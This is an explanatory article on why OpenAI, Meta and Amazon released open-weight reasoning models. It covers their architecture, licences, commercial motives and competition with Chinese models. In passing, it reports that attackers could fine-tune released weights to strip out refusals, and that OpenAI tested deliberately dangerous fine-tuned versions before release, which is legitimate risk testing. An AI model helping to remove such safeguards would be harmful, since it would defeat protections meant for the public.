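# Why closed AI developers release open-weight reasoning models: security, cost and competition with Chinese models

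## What an open-weight release is and which closed developers have made one

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine how it responds. Anyone with the weights and a large enough computer can run the model without the developer's help. A closed model's weights stay on servers that the developer controls or licenses, and customers send requests to those servers and pay for the answers.

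OpenAI, Meta and Amazon have all built closed models, and each has also published the weights of a strong reasoning model, meaning one that writes out intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, Meta released Muse Spark Open in October 2026, and Amazon released Ergo in December 2026. People disagree about why. The companies say that customers want control over their own AI. Others say that a free model helps to sell other products, or that the companies are competing for developers with Chinese open-weight models. Critics worry that nobody can stop misuse once the weights are out. The files and legal terms were different in each release.

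### How such a model works

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, units that are often parts of words. It computes how likely each possible next token is given the tokens so far, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Engineers call this inference. Inference doesn't change the model's weights, which are set during training, so a company can release them as a finished file.

The larger of the two gpt-oss models, gpt-oss-120b, has 116.8 billion parameters (for practical purposes, weights), but it uses only 5.1 billion of them to produce any one token because it has a mixture-of-experts design. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the model has 36 layers, each containing 128 small networks called experts. In each layer, a component called the router scores all 128 experts for each token, and only the four with the highest scores process it. The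 layer then adds up their outputs, counting those from higher-scoring experts more heavily.

The 5.1 billion figure follows from OpenAI's parameter counts. Each token uses four of the 128 experts, or about 3.6 billion of their 114.7 billion parameters. It also uses the attention weights, which relate it to the tokens before it (just under 1 billion), and the table that turns the model's final state into scores for the next token (about 0.6 billion). For each token, gpt-oss-120b therefore does roughly the arithmetic of a 5-billion-parameter model, but the computer has to keep all 116.8 billion parameters available because the next token may need different experts. Muse Spark Open and Ergo work the same way at a much larger scale. Each uses about a twentieth of its parameters per token, and Ergo's active parameters alone number nearly half of gpt-oss-120b's total.

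Models learn to reason in a later stage of training. OpenAI trained gpt-oss on coding, mathematics and science problems using reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that leads to good results. The techniques were similar to those behind its closed model o3. The finished model writes a "chain of thought" before its answer, and the user can set the effort to low, medium or high. On the 2025 questions of the AIME, an American school mathematics contest, gpt-oss-120b without tools scored 50.4% at low effort, 80.0% at medium and 92.5% at high. Higher effort uses more tokens, and the smaller gpt-oss-20b wrote more than 20,000 of them per AIME problem on average.

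OpenAI's gpt-oss models scored close to, but below, its best closed models of the time. In OpenAI's own tests, the larger model beat o3-mini and came near o4-mini. On a set of knowledge questions in 14 languages, it averaged 81.3%, against 85.2% for o4-mini and 88.8% for o3.

### What the developers published and what they kept

Journalists and companies often call such releases "open source", but the companies released less than that term implies. Open-source software comes with its source code, so that others can study it and rebuild the program. The nearest equivalent for an AI model would include the training code and enough information about the training data for a skilled outsider to make something similar. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the usual definition of open source, asks for roughly that. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox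 browser, examined sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none supplied the information about training data that the OSI definition calls for. It also describes a fuller release, in which a Swiss public consortium published a national model's weights, data and training code together.

OpenAI, Meta and Amazon did not release their training data. OpenAI described its data in a few sentences, as trillions of tokens of text focused on science, coding and general knowledge and filtered to remove hazardous material, especially on biosecurity. It published the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) and reference code for the model's tools and message format. It did not release several versions of gpt-oss-120b that it had fine-tuned (trained further) to find out how dangerous an attacker could make the model.

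Meta released its model with code for fast inference and support for two kinds of further training, according to PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026). Meta disclosed less about the original training. Riley's *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* (2026) cites a technical write-up by the model-sharing site Hugging Face, which mentions "real developer workflows" such as long debugging sessions. This describes the data in too little detail for anyone to rebuild the model.

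Amazon (2026) called Ergo "a fully open-weights model", but "fully" refers only to the weights. Some of the evidence for Ergo's quality is private. Amazon's most favourable comparison uses an internal benchmark of tasks from its own businesses. Amazon kept these tasks out of the training data, which makes the test fairer, but outsiders cannot rerun it because the benchmark is unpublished.

How much the missing training data matter depends on what someone wants to do with the model. A researcher needs the data to check whether the model saw the test questions in training, as does a publisher who suspects that it learned from pirated books. A bank that wants to run a model in its own building needs only the weights, which it can also fine-tune on its own documents. Most of the dispute about security and cost concerns users like the bank.

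### Three ways to use a model

Customers normally use a closed model through the developer's API, which lets their software send requests to a model on someone else's servers. The developer can watch for abuse, change the model quickly or cut a customer off. A developer that releases a model's weights can still offer access through an API. Amazon, for example, sells access to Ergo on Bedrock, its cloud service for AI models.

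An open-weight release also allows third-party hosting, in which a company other than the developer or the user runs the model and sells access. For the customer, this is much like using the developer's API. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) names seven API platforms that offered the model on the first day, including Groq, Fireworks AI and Together AI. Amazon both hosts other firms' models and develops its own. *AWS adds open-weight AI model Ergo for agentic coding and complex workloads* (Gillin, 2026) reports that Amazon's Bedrock already offered more than 100 open-weight models before Ergo, Amazon's own model.

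Self-hosting means running the model on hardware that the user controls. It is the only arrangement in which no outside provider takes part in inference, so the user also loses any protections a provider would supply. OpenAI's model card warned that determined attackers could fine-tune the released weights to remove the model's refusals, and that OpenAI could then neither add safeguards nor revoke access. It also said that businesses might have to rebuild protections that OpenAI's own products include. OpenAI called the document a model card instead of its usual "system card" because other people would build the systems.

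A company that uses an open-weight model therefore does not always keep its data on its own servers. If it uses Muse Spark Open through a hosting company, it still sends its prompts to somebody else's servers.

### From GPT-2 to Ergo

OpenAI published weights before it became known for closed models. In 2019 it released GPT-2 in stages because it feared misuse, starting with the smallest version and finishing with the full 1.5-billion-parameter model that November. In 2020 it offered GPT-3 through an API without releasing the weights, and it later did the same with GPT-4 and its reasoning models. On 5 August 2025 it released the two gpt-oss models, its first open-weight language models in almost six years. Two days later it launched GPT-5, a stronger model, without releasing the weights.

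Amazon had a shorter history of closed models. Faisal (2026) notes in *Amazon Unveils Ergo, Its First Open-Weights AI Model for Coding Agents* that the company's earlier Nova models were closed. Ergo, which Amazon announced on 1 December 2026 at its annual cloud conference, was the first product of a research team assembled 11 months before. Peter DeSantis, the senior vice president in charge, conceded at the conference that Ergo was "not quite as good as the latest generation of closed-weight models". He was apparently referring to other companies' models, since every closed model in the comparison table that Amazon published with the launch comes from Anthropic or OpenAI. Unlike OpenAI and Meta, Amazon has not put a stronger model of its own on sale alongside its open-weight one, though it may have one in the laboratory.

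Meta, by contrast, started with open weights. It published the weights of its Llama models from 2023 and was the best-known American advocate of doing so. It then reorganised its AI work and launched Muse Spark as a closed model on 8 April 2026. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) describes a clean break with Llama, which had met a middling reception. DeepLearning.AI's article *Life After Llama* also describes the launch as a turn away from open weights.

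Meta's turn to closed models was never complete. On the day of the launch, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote that the Muse family would include new open-source models. The first was Muse Glimmer, a small model with 30 billion parameters, released in August and covered on the 10th in SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026). Muse Spark Open followed on 15 October. Meta made it from Muse Spark 1.2, the August version of its closed model, and gave it extra safety training because it would run without the guardrails of Meta's own services. By then Meta was already offering a better model, Muse Wonder. *Meta Introduces Muse Wonder AI Model To Enable Advanced Agent Tasks* (Faridi, 2026) reports that Meta released it on 12 October with a more powerful variant, Muse Wonder Full. Kitson (2026) writes in *Meta expands its AI offering with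 open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Meta wants to keep Muse Wonder proprietary.

Meta's release therefore needs a different explanation from OpenAI's and Amazon's. Those two companies had closed models and opened one. Meta had released the weights of its leading models for three years, and its decision to stop needs explaining as much as its decision to resume. Its return to open releases in October was also more limited than its old policy, because it now keeps its best model closed.

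### The licences

Anyone who downloads the weights also accepts a licence, and the one for gpt-oss differs from those of other releases. OpenAI used Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that lets individuals and companies of any size use, change and sell the material without paying a fee. OpenAI also added its own usage policy.

Meta wrote a new licence for Muse Spark Open. Its announcement mentions only "limited commercial terms" that let many developers use the model for free, and gives no figure. Riley reports that developers pay nothing to adapt the model or build it into their own software, but a company that sells it as a hosted service needs a separate agreement with Meta once its gross revenue passes $20 million over a 12-month period. Riley also reports that products built on the model must carry the label "Built with Muse Spark Open", and that the licence bans military and critical-infrastructure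 uses. That ban alone would disqualify it as an open-source licence, because the OSI's definition forbids discrimination against fields of endeavour.

Amazon also wrote its own licence for Ergo, which Cornelißen (2026), in *Amazon Ergo*, judges generous but not open source. Gillin reports that organisations may run, fine-tune, modify and redistribute the model without charge, subject to an acceptable use policy, and mentions no revenue limit. KBY Technologies' *Amazon Ergo Open-Weight Model* adds a condition for hosts: a firm that sells hosted access needs a separate agreement if its group's revenue exceeds $20 million in 12 months. Both $20 million figures rest on press reports, so a hosting company would want to read the licences themselves before relying on them.

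| | gpt-oss (OpenAI) | Muse Spark Open (Meta) | Ergo (Amazon) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release date | 5 August 2025 | 15 October 2026 | 1 December 2026 |
| Total parameters | 116.8 billion (120b); 20.9 billion (20b) | 816 billion | 1.1 trillion |
| Active parameters per token | 5.1 billion (120b); 3.6 billion (20b) | 42 billion | 55 billion |
| Inputs accepted | Text | Text, images, audio, video | Text |
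| Licence | Apache 2.0, plus a usage policy | Muse Model License | Amazon's own open-weight licence |
| Conditions on commercial use | No revenue limit | Separate agreement for hosts above $20 million in revenue, label on products, no military or critical-infrastructure use (Riley) | Separate agreement for hosts above $20 million in group revenue (KBY Technologies); acceptable use policy (Gillin) |
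| Stronger model kept closed | o3, then GPT-5 | Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full | None on sale at launch |

Meta had put commercial conditions on open weights before. Its 2024 licence for Llama 3.2 required attribution and compliance with a use policy, and it set a further commercial term for companies with more than 700 million monthly active users, which only a few of the world's largest technology companies had. Muse Spark Open's limit of $20 million in revenue applies to far smaller firms, but only if they sell access to the model. A manufacturer with billions in sales can run it for its own staff without paying Meta, while a modest cloud company above the limit has to negotiate to rent it out. Meta did not apply the new terms to Muse Glimmer, the smaller model it released in August 2026, which cloud companies would have less reason to rent out. The copy of its model card that arpecious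 posted on Hugging Face, in *Optime 30B*, lists the Apache 2.0 licence.

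## The developers' own account: customer control and wider access

OpenAI, Meta and Amazon all say they released their models for customers who want control over how they run AI, and for people who could not otherwise afford it or lawfully use it. These claims are largely true, but they were also largely true while the companies kept their models closed. They also don't explain why OpenAI and Meta each published one model and held back a better one.

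### The reasons the companies give

OpenAI's case is strongest for organisations that cannot use a closed, hosted model at all. Some governments forbid certain data from leaving the country, and some agencies are not allowed to use an outside cloud service. OpenAI argued in *Open weights and AI for all* (2025) that open weights let such institutions use advanced AI "while keeping sensitive information under local control".

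Other customers can use an API but want more than it offers. In April 2025, Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, said that startups and developers had asked for specialised fine-tuning, adjustable response times and the option of running models on their own premises (quoted in Willison, 2025). Before the launch, OpenAI worked on such uses with AI Sweden, the French telecoms company Orange and the data company Snowflake. VentureBeat reports that the Swedish project was a version of the model fine-tuned on Swedish.

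OpenAI also argued that free weights would reach people its paid services did not. *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) lists emerging markets and small organisations that lack the budget for proprietary models. The smaller gpt-oss model needs only 16 gigabytes of memory, which many laptops have. OpenAI planned to offer both models to allied governments and to charities that its nonprofit arm funds. It likened the probable effect to that of Linux, the free operating system that runs many of the world's servers, because all users would have access to each other's improvements. It hoped safety research would benefit in the same way.

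OpenAI presented open and closed models as serving different needs. It had told the White House in March 2025 that open versus closed was "a false choice", and its president, Greg Brockman, called gpt-oss "complementary" to the company's other products. The launch post advised developers who wanted image input or built-in tools to keep using the API. Whether the free model also helps sell the paid one is a separate question about profit.

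Amazon gives customer control as its main reason for releasing open weights. Mzekandaba (2026), in *AWS unveils open-weight AI model Ergo*, quotes Peter DeSantis telling the company's conference that having the weights "puts you in control of AI". DeSantis also gave a narrower reason, that customers had asked Amazon for a competitive open model, particularly one from a US provider. He said customers were increasingly trying to move their work to open-weight models, but only a few models were good enough and most of those came from Chinese companies. He added that customers worried about security, new regulations and whether the supply would continue.

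Meta said less about its motives. It presented Muse Spark Open as part of bringing "personal superintelligence" to everyone, including people who want to run advanced models at home, and as a contribution to safety research. It also wrote that it wanted "everyone to have access to the best models", but three days earlier it had launched a better model, Muse Wonder. On the day of that launch, Constantin (2026) noted in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* that Meta had not said whether it would publish Muse Wonder's weights.

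Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, then explained why the company was keeping Muse Wonder closed. Kitson, citing a Bloomberg report, writes that Wang said Meta generally would not open its most advanced technology for security and performance reasons, but promised good open alternatives. Kitson contrasts this with a recent podcast in which Mark Zuckerberg suggested that it could be dangerous if competitors kept their most powerful models secret.

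### Why OpenAI had stayed closed

OpenAI's founders discussed becoming less open within weeks of starting the organisation. In a January 2016 email, co-founder Ilya Sutskever took up the argument that if AI improved very suddenly and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with enough hardware to build the unsafe kind. He concluded that OpenAI should share less as it got closer to its goal, and wrote that the "Open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from the results. Elon Musk, another co-founder, replied "yup". Musk later sued OpenAI for abandoning its original mission, and an OpenAI lawyer confronted him with that reply at the 2026 trial, according to The Verge's *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*.

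In 2019, OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, saying it feared that people would use the model to produce deceptive text in bulk. It published the largest version only after reporting that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

OpenAI gave more reasons in 2020 for selling GPT-3 through an API. It said that revenue would pay for research and that it could respond if somebody abused the service. It also argued that an API would help smaller companies, because the model was so large that hardly anyone except big companies could have run it. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI added competition as a reason for secrecy, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models as grounds for withholding the model's size, design and training methods. Withholding these details is a stricter kind of secrecy than keeping the weights on its own servers.

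### Were the reasons for opening new?

Customers wanted control before 2025. Banks, hospitals and ministries had rules about where their data could go throughout the years when OpenAI offered only an API. Lightcap gave the best reply to this objection when he said that demand to run models everywhere was growing as the models improved. This is plausible, since few organisations would buy and maintain hardware for a model that could do little useful work.

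OpenAI gives wider access as a reason for releasing weights, but in 2020 it gave the same reason for staying closed. The two positions are compatible because the technology changed in between. GPT-3 used all 175 billion of its parameters for every token, while gpt-oss-120b has a mixture-of-experts design that keeps the arithmetic per token low. OpenAI also stores most of the newer model's weights in about four bits each, so the whole model fits on a single 80-gigabyte processor, which a small company could rent. But since 2023 Meta had been publishing Llama models that small companies could run, so the technical obstacle had gone at least two years before OpenAI acted.

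Amazon's narrower reason, that customers wanted an American alternative to Chinese open-weight models, explains the timing better. Customers had reason to ask for one only once the Chinese models were among the best available, which happened during 2025. This reason is about competition, though DeSantis presented it as a customer request.

Meta had said much the same about Llama, so it has to explain why this reason stopped applying in April 2026 and then applied again. Particle.news' *Meta’s AI Chief Says Open‑Source Playbook Hit a Wall for Frontier Models*, a summary of a Bloomberg interview, attributes the April decision to safety. Wang said that Meta had kept Muse Spark proprietary after early training showed signs of elevated risk, including biological risk. In October, Meta said that it had given the open version extra safety training and that the model met the release thresholds in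 Meta's own safety framework. That might explain the six-month wait. Extra training alone would be a weak explanation, though, because anyone with the weights can try to train the refusals away, as OpenAI had warned about gpt-oss.

### Why OpenAI acted in 2025

The first public sign of OpenAI's change of policy came in early 2025, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a Reddit question-and-answer session that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" over open-source AI. He added that not everybody at OpenAI agreed and that it was not the top priority. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released its open-weight reasoning model R1 weeks earlier. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*, connects Altman's remark with R1's release, and describes gpt-oss as clearly a strategic response to open-source competition as well as an attempt to give users what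 they wanted.

Altman announced on 31 March 2025 that an open-weight reasoning model would follow "in the coming months". Reuters' *OpenAI plans to release open-weight language model in coming months* reports that OpenAI intended to ask developers first how to make it useful. VentureBeat reports that OpenAI chose the Apache 2.0 licence because a permissive licence was developers' top request in those conversations. Altman postponed the model twice, in June and in July. The second time, he said that OpenAI needed to run more safety tests because nobody can take weights back once they are out.

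OpenAI's long-standing worry about misuse delayed the release by some weeks but did not prevent it. To test the risk, OpenAI trained deliberately dangerous versions of gpt-oss-120b, which stayed below the "High" level for biology and cybersecurity in its safety framework. It said that this finding informed its decision to publish. The tests can explain why the model came out in August instead of July, but not why OpenAI wanted to publish an open-weight model.

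OpenAI also faced pressure from people who thought it had betrayed its origins. ScienceAlert (2025) mentions demands that it share its work in the spirit of the nonprofit it had once been, and Musk made the same complaint in his lawsuit. But Musk first sued in February 2024, so this pressure explains the timing less well than DeepSeek does.

Before launching gpt-oss, OpenAI told journalists that most of its API customers already used open-weight models from other developers alongside its paid ones, though it declined to give numbers or name the models. This supports Lightcap's claim that customers wanted something the API did not provide, but it also means that they had found it elsewhere. A bank that wanted to run a model in its own building in the summer of 2025 could already choose from several good ones, and gpt-oss gave it one more option. The release mattered more to OpenAI, because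 some of its customers' work was going to other companies' models. Control explains well why customers download open weights, but a developer needs a further reason to supply them, such as keeping those customers.

The same point applies to Amazon, whose Bedrock service already hosted other developers' open-weight models. A customer could have had control without Amazon training a model. If DeSantis is right, those customers lacked a strong model that didn't come from China. Amazon's comparison gives this some support. On DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, Muse Spark Open scored 56.6%, against 77.9% for the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro and 74.2% for Ergo.

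### What OpenAI's leaders wrote in private

Public statements of motive are selective, but the Musk lawsuit has produced some evidence of how OpenAI's leaders discussed open source privately. Heath's *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* reproduces 2022 text messages that the court unsealed before the trial. At the time, OpenAI's leaders were worried about Stability AI, which was known for publishing its models. Sutskever, then chief scientist, complained that OpenAI was treating open source as a "side show" and was not going far enough "to really hurt stability".

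Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, wrote that the company was missing a chance to set standards among a growing group of developers who were "hungry to build things". She argued that OpenAI should bring its technology to as many people as possible, and that in the long term this would maximise its chance of "maintaining lead, reducing competition". But she objected to rushing something out within a couple of weeks just because Stability was about to publish a similar model, which she wrote was not in line with her motivations at all.

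These messages are too old to settle why OpenAI released gpt-oss. Both writers left the company in 2024, and they were discussing a different rival in a much smaller market. The messages do suggest that wide access and competitive advantage can both motivate the same release. Murati gave both reasons in a single message and saw wide access as a route to competitive advantage. Her objection to the rushed release also suggests that her case for access was not merely a cover for wanting to beat Stability. OpenAI made a similar argument in public in 2025, when it wrote that the most widely adopted models shape global standards, but the advantage it had in mind was for the United States rather than the company.

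### Why these models and not better ones

A developer whose main aim was wide access would probably release small models that run on ordinary machines. OpenAI's choice of sizes fits that aim well, but Meta's does not. Meta demonstrated Muse Spark Open "at home" on two Apple Mac Studio computers with up to 512 gigabytes of memory each, together about 64 times what gpt-oss-20b needs. The much smaller Muse Glimmer better fits Meta's language about access for everyone. People without expensive hardware will mostly use Muse Spark Open and the even larger Ergo through hosting companies, which the reported licence terms burden most. The terms therefore suit customer control better than wide access.

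The aim of giving customers control does not explain why OpenAI kept its best models closed. A ministry that cannot use the cloud would presumably want the strongest model it can get, and one that reads images as well as text. OpenAI instead released gpt-oss, which handles only text and is weaker than o3, and kept GPT-5 closed. Safety explains part of this. OpenAI treated GPT-5's reasoning model as High capability in biology, which would have ruled out its release under the standard that gpt-oss had to meet. But OpenAI also kept o3 closed, although it did not class o3 as High. It may have feared that attackers could fine-tune o3 into something more dangerous, though it did not give that reason when it launched gpt-oss.

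Protecting trade secrets is a more likely explanation. Goldman reports that Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, thinks OpenAI deliberately built gpt-oss from publicly known components so that publishing it would reveal nothing about how its best models worked. Aleksa Gordic, a former Google DeepMind researcher, told Goldman that a company in this position wants to be as useful as possible to the public while minimising business risk, and that gpt-oss was the best OpenAI could do given both aims. Both men were judging from outside, but their explanation matches the reason OpenAI gave in 2023, when it cited competition as well as safety, and it applies to o3 as well as GPT-5.

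Meta published the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its August model, after replacing it twice, with Muse Spark 1.3 on 2 September and Muse Wonder in October. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, reported that Meta would not say whether it would open Muse Spark 1.3. In April, when the original Muse Spark was Meta's newest model, The Next Web (2026) suggested that publishing it would have lost Meta the advantage of a secret design while rivals were trying to close a gap in capability. Meta was already saying then that it hoped to open later versions. By October, it had less to lose from publishing an older model.

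Kitson mentions another possible motive. The EU's AI Act exempts open-source models from some of its documentation rules. This probably mattered little for Muse Spark Open, because the exemption covers only genuinely open-source models that pose no systemic risk, and Meta's licence forbids whole fields of use.

Amazon's account looks strongest in this comparison because Ergo was the best model Amazon had. The account would look weaker if the company later sold a better model without releasing its weights.

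### OpenAI since gpt-oss

VentureBeat noted at the launch that OpenAI had not committed to any schedule for further open-weight releases. OpenAI does not appear to have published a general-purpose successor since. It listed nine releases between 9 July and 4 November 2026, including GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, and none was an open-weight model. It still used gpt-oss-120b as a test model in August 2026, when it reported the first results from its own inference chip in *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference*. This is weak evidence about its plans, since a public model is convenient for a benchmark that others may want to check.

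In August 2025, OpenAI gave its fullest explanation so far of why it publishes weights, and it has not withdrawn any part of it. That explanation centred on customers who cannot send their data to an outside service. OpenAI has apparently released no newer general-purpose model that these customers can run, while its API customers have moved on to GPT-6.

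## The commercial account: opening one model to sell another product

A developer can profit from giving a model away if the free model raises sales of something else. Economists call two products complements when a lower price or wider use of one increases demand for the other. Cheaper printers, for example, increase demand for ink. A language model has many complements. Users need processors to run it, or a cloud company to run it for them. They may also buy agents (software that uses a model to carry out multi-step tasks), pay consultants to adapt the model to their work, or send their hardest problems to a stronger closed model.

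Sales of complementary products could explain why a company would pay to supply weights that customers want for their own reasons. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025), a study of AI supply chains, uses the term "strategic market openness" for releases that serve a firm's wider goals. One of its cases is Google, which benefited because openness led customers to use its specialised AI servers.

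### What each company has to sell

Amazon fits this account best because it rents out computing power, and running Ergo, its model with 1.1 trillion parameters, takes a lot of it. Customers can download Ergo for free or pay Amazon to run it on Bedrock, at $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens, as Millward (2026) reports in *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*. They can also use it in Kiro, Amazon's software for coding with agents.

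Amazon tuned Ergo for its own Trainium chips, which gives customers a reason to prefer its servers. Mzekandaba writes that Amazon designed the model together with Trainium3SR, a system that pairs its Trainium3 processor with a second chip built around very fast memory. Ergo produces more than 400 tokens per second on Trainium3 alone and 2,200 in a preview mode that adds the second chip. Amazon has not yet announced a price for the faster mode. TechCrunch, quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026), found it a little unclear how easily companies could initially run Ergo on their own infrastructure.

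Customers can still go elsewhere, since Amazon also supplies Ergo in packages for vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running open-weight models. Peter DeSantis said that Amazon would tune its partners' models for the new hardware too, so it can earn money from the chips whichever model a customer chooses. Amazon also had little to lose by making Ergo free, because it had no stronger model of its own on sale and a Bedrock customer who switches to Ergo from another company's model still pays Amazon for the computing.

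For Meta, the link between a free model and revenue is less direct. Futurum Group's *Meta Reopens Its Models* notes that Meta makes its money from advertising, and may later make it from subscriptions and devices, while its rivals sell access to models. Meta first charged outside developers for a model in July 2026, when it began selling access to Muse Spark 1.1, according to American Companies' *Meta Launches Paid Muse Spark 1.1 API for Developers*. Meta now also has a coding tool, Muse Code, which it ran on Muse Spark Open in its desktop demonstration. A developer who starts by using Muse Code with the open model could presumably move to a paid Meta model later without learning a new tool.

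Meta may also earn money from Muse Spark Open itself. Large hosting companies need a separate agreement with Meta, as Riley reports, and Meta can charge for it. Meta's announcement doesn't give the terms, but the hosts' prices are a clue to them. On the day after the release, ModelIndex.ai's *Muse Spark Open API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed five hosts, all charging $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens. Meta had charged the same prices for Muse Spark 1.1 in July.

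Five competing hosts would normally have some reason to undercut one another. Their agreements may set a minimum price or give Meta a share of the revenue, or the hosts may have copied Meta's price on the first day. A minimum price would also help Meta by preventing hosts from undercutting its own API.

Meta gives up data when people run the model themselves, as Futurum Group points out about the smaller Muse Glimmer. The data are evidently worth something to Meta. Vercel's *Muse Spark 1.2 Contributor* lists a version of Muse Spark 1.2 at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.20 per million output tokens for customers who let Meta train on their prompts and the model's answers. A million input and a million output tokens cost $0.30 in total on those terms, compared with $5.50 for Muse Spark Open from the hosts. But a company that runs a model in its own building to protect its records would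 probably never have accepted that offer, so Meta loses little data from that kind of customer.

OpenAI's main complement to gpt-oss is its own stronger models. A developer might use gpt-oss for routine requests and pay OpenAI for the difficult ones. According to the model card, gpt-oss is compatible with the Responses API, an interface to OpenAI's paid models, and follows the same system of message roles. Software written for gpt-oss should therefore need few changes to call a paid model. Paying customers should find it equally easy to move routine work to gpt-oss.

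The release fits less well with the rest of OpenAI's business. In *The full stack behind abundant intelligence*, Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, describes a cycle in which better models lead to better products, which bring more demand and usage. OpenAI then uses what it learns to improve the whole system. A copy of gpt-oss on a customer's server adds little to this cycle because OpenAI cannot see how people use it.

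Releasing the free model does not help OpenAI sell chips either. OpenAI tested its Jalapeño chip on gpt-oss-120b and got about 1.9 times as much work per unit of power as from the comparison system. But it plans to install Jalapeño in its own computing infrastructure. Cheaper inference there would let revenue grow faster than the cost of serving customers, but only for work that OpenAI runs itself.

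### When a free model pays for itself

Copying a file of weights costs almost nothing, but some paying customers may switch to the free model. The release raises profit only if the developer gains more margin on complementary products than it loses from those customers. Margin is a customer's payment minus the cost of serving them. Counting lost revenue instead would overstate the loss, since customers who leave also stop using the developer's processors.

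The following figures are invented. A developer has 1,000 customers, each worth $100 in margin. It releases a free model, and 5% of them switch to it, so the developer loses $5,000. The model also attracts 2,000 new users, and 4% of them buy a service that earns $100 in margin per buyer. That brings in $8,000, for a net gain of $3,000. If 10% of the existing customers switch instead, the developer loses $10,000, for a net loss of $2,000. It breaks even when 8% switch.

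Customers who would have left for a rival's open model anyway should not count as losses from the release. Suppose a release brings in $8,000 from other products, while 100 customers who each paid $100 switch to the open model. If 60 of them were about to move to a Chinese open-weight model, the developer would have lost their $6,000 anyway, so the release costs it only the $4,000 from the other 40. The developer therefore gains $4,000 compared with releasing nothing, rather than losing $2,000. It may also find it easier to sell other services to those 60 customers while they use its model than after they have adopted a competitor's.

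OpenAI had some grounds for this reasoning in 2025, since it said that most of its API customers were already using other developers' open-weight models. But those customers were still paying OpenAI, and it did not say how much of their work they had moved to those models. The more work they were already moving, the less OpenAI risked by releasing gpt-oss.

Gains need the same correction. If 30 of the 80 buyers in the example would have bought the paid service anyway, the release earned $5,000 instead of $8,000, and the developer only breaks even if 5% of customers switch. Customers who stay may also bargain for lower prices. If keeping the remaining 950 requires a $5 discount for each, that costs the developer another $4,750, more than the original net gain of $3,000.

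The developer also has to pay to develop the model. OpenAI's training run for gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million processor-hours on Nvidia H100s. At an assumed rent of $2 per processor-hour, that is about $4.2 million, before salaries, data and safety tests. Sam Altman described gpt-oss as "the result of billions of dollars of research", as Goldman reports, but OpenAI presumably needed most of that research for its paid models anyway. Only the extra spending counts against the release, and for a company as large as OpenAI it is small and matters much less than the number of customers who stop paying.

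### Why developers open a model below their best

A better free model attracts more new users, but it also leads more customers to stop paying. A company that sells access to models therefore wants its free one to be good enough to build with, but weak enough that customers with demanding work keep paying.

The gap between gpt-oss-120b and OpenAI's paid models varied by task. On HealthBench, a test built on realistic health conversations, it nearly matched o3 and clearly beat o4-mini. On a knowledge test in 14 languages, it trailed both. It scored 6 points below o3 in French (84.6% against 90.6%) and almost 16 points below in Yoruba (62.4% against 78.0%). On these scores, a company that answers health questions had little reason to pay for o3, but one with many Yoruba-speaking customers had a good reason to.

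The gpt-oss model card gave no scores for GPT-5, which OpenAI launched two days later. Customers who had just learned that a free model came close to o4-mini could then pay for a better one. This order suited OpenAI commercially, but the company may not have planned it, since it had already postponed gpt-oss twice.

Kitson reports that Meta had provided no performance data for Muse Wonder, so the gap between it and Muse Spark Open is hard to measure. Tests that Amazon ran for the launch of Ergo allow a rough guess. Muse Spark Open scored 56.6% on DeepSWE, while two leading closed models, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, each scored about 71%. On Terminal-Bench Science, a set of scientific tasks, Muse Spark Open scored 1.0% and GPT-6 Astra scored 67.9%. If Muse Wonder is at the frontier, as Meta maintains, customers with that kind of work have a strong reason to pay for it.

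Releasing a small model puts even less revenue at risk. Futurum Group argues that publishing Muse Glimmer cost Meta almost no revenue it could realistically have earned. Similarly small models from Google, Alibaba and the French company Mistral were already competing for the same customers.

Amazon had less reason to hold back, because it sells computing. Ergo scored slightly higher than both closed models on DeepSWE. It was well behind them elsewhere, with 21.3% on Terminal-Bench Science, and on Amazon's private benchmark it scored 65.4% against 85.3% for Opus 5.5. These results are consistent with Amazon wanting as many people as possible to run its model, but also with Amazon simply publishing the best model it could make.

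A developer can weaken its free model only so far, because other developers also publish weights. In Meta's own comparison, the Chinese model Kimi K3 scored 85 on the coding test Terminal-Bench 2.1, while Meta's Muse Spark Open scored 76.4. A programmer who can download Kimi K3 for free may never try Meta's model, in which case Meta gains no new user to sell another product to.

### Passing the cost of inference to others

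Every answer from a language model takes processor time, so a company that sells access needs more hardware as demand grows. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, unveiled the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 on 17 July 2026 and stopped accepting new subscriptions three days later because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. The company still planned to publish the model's weights by 27 July.

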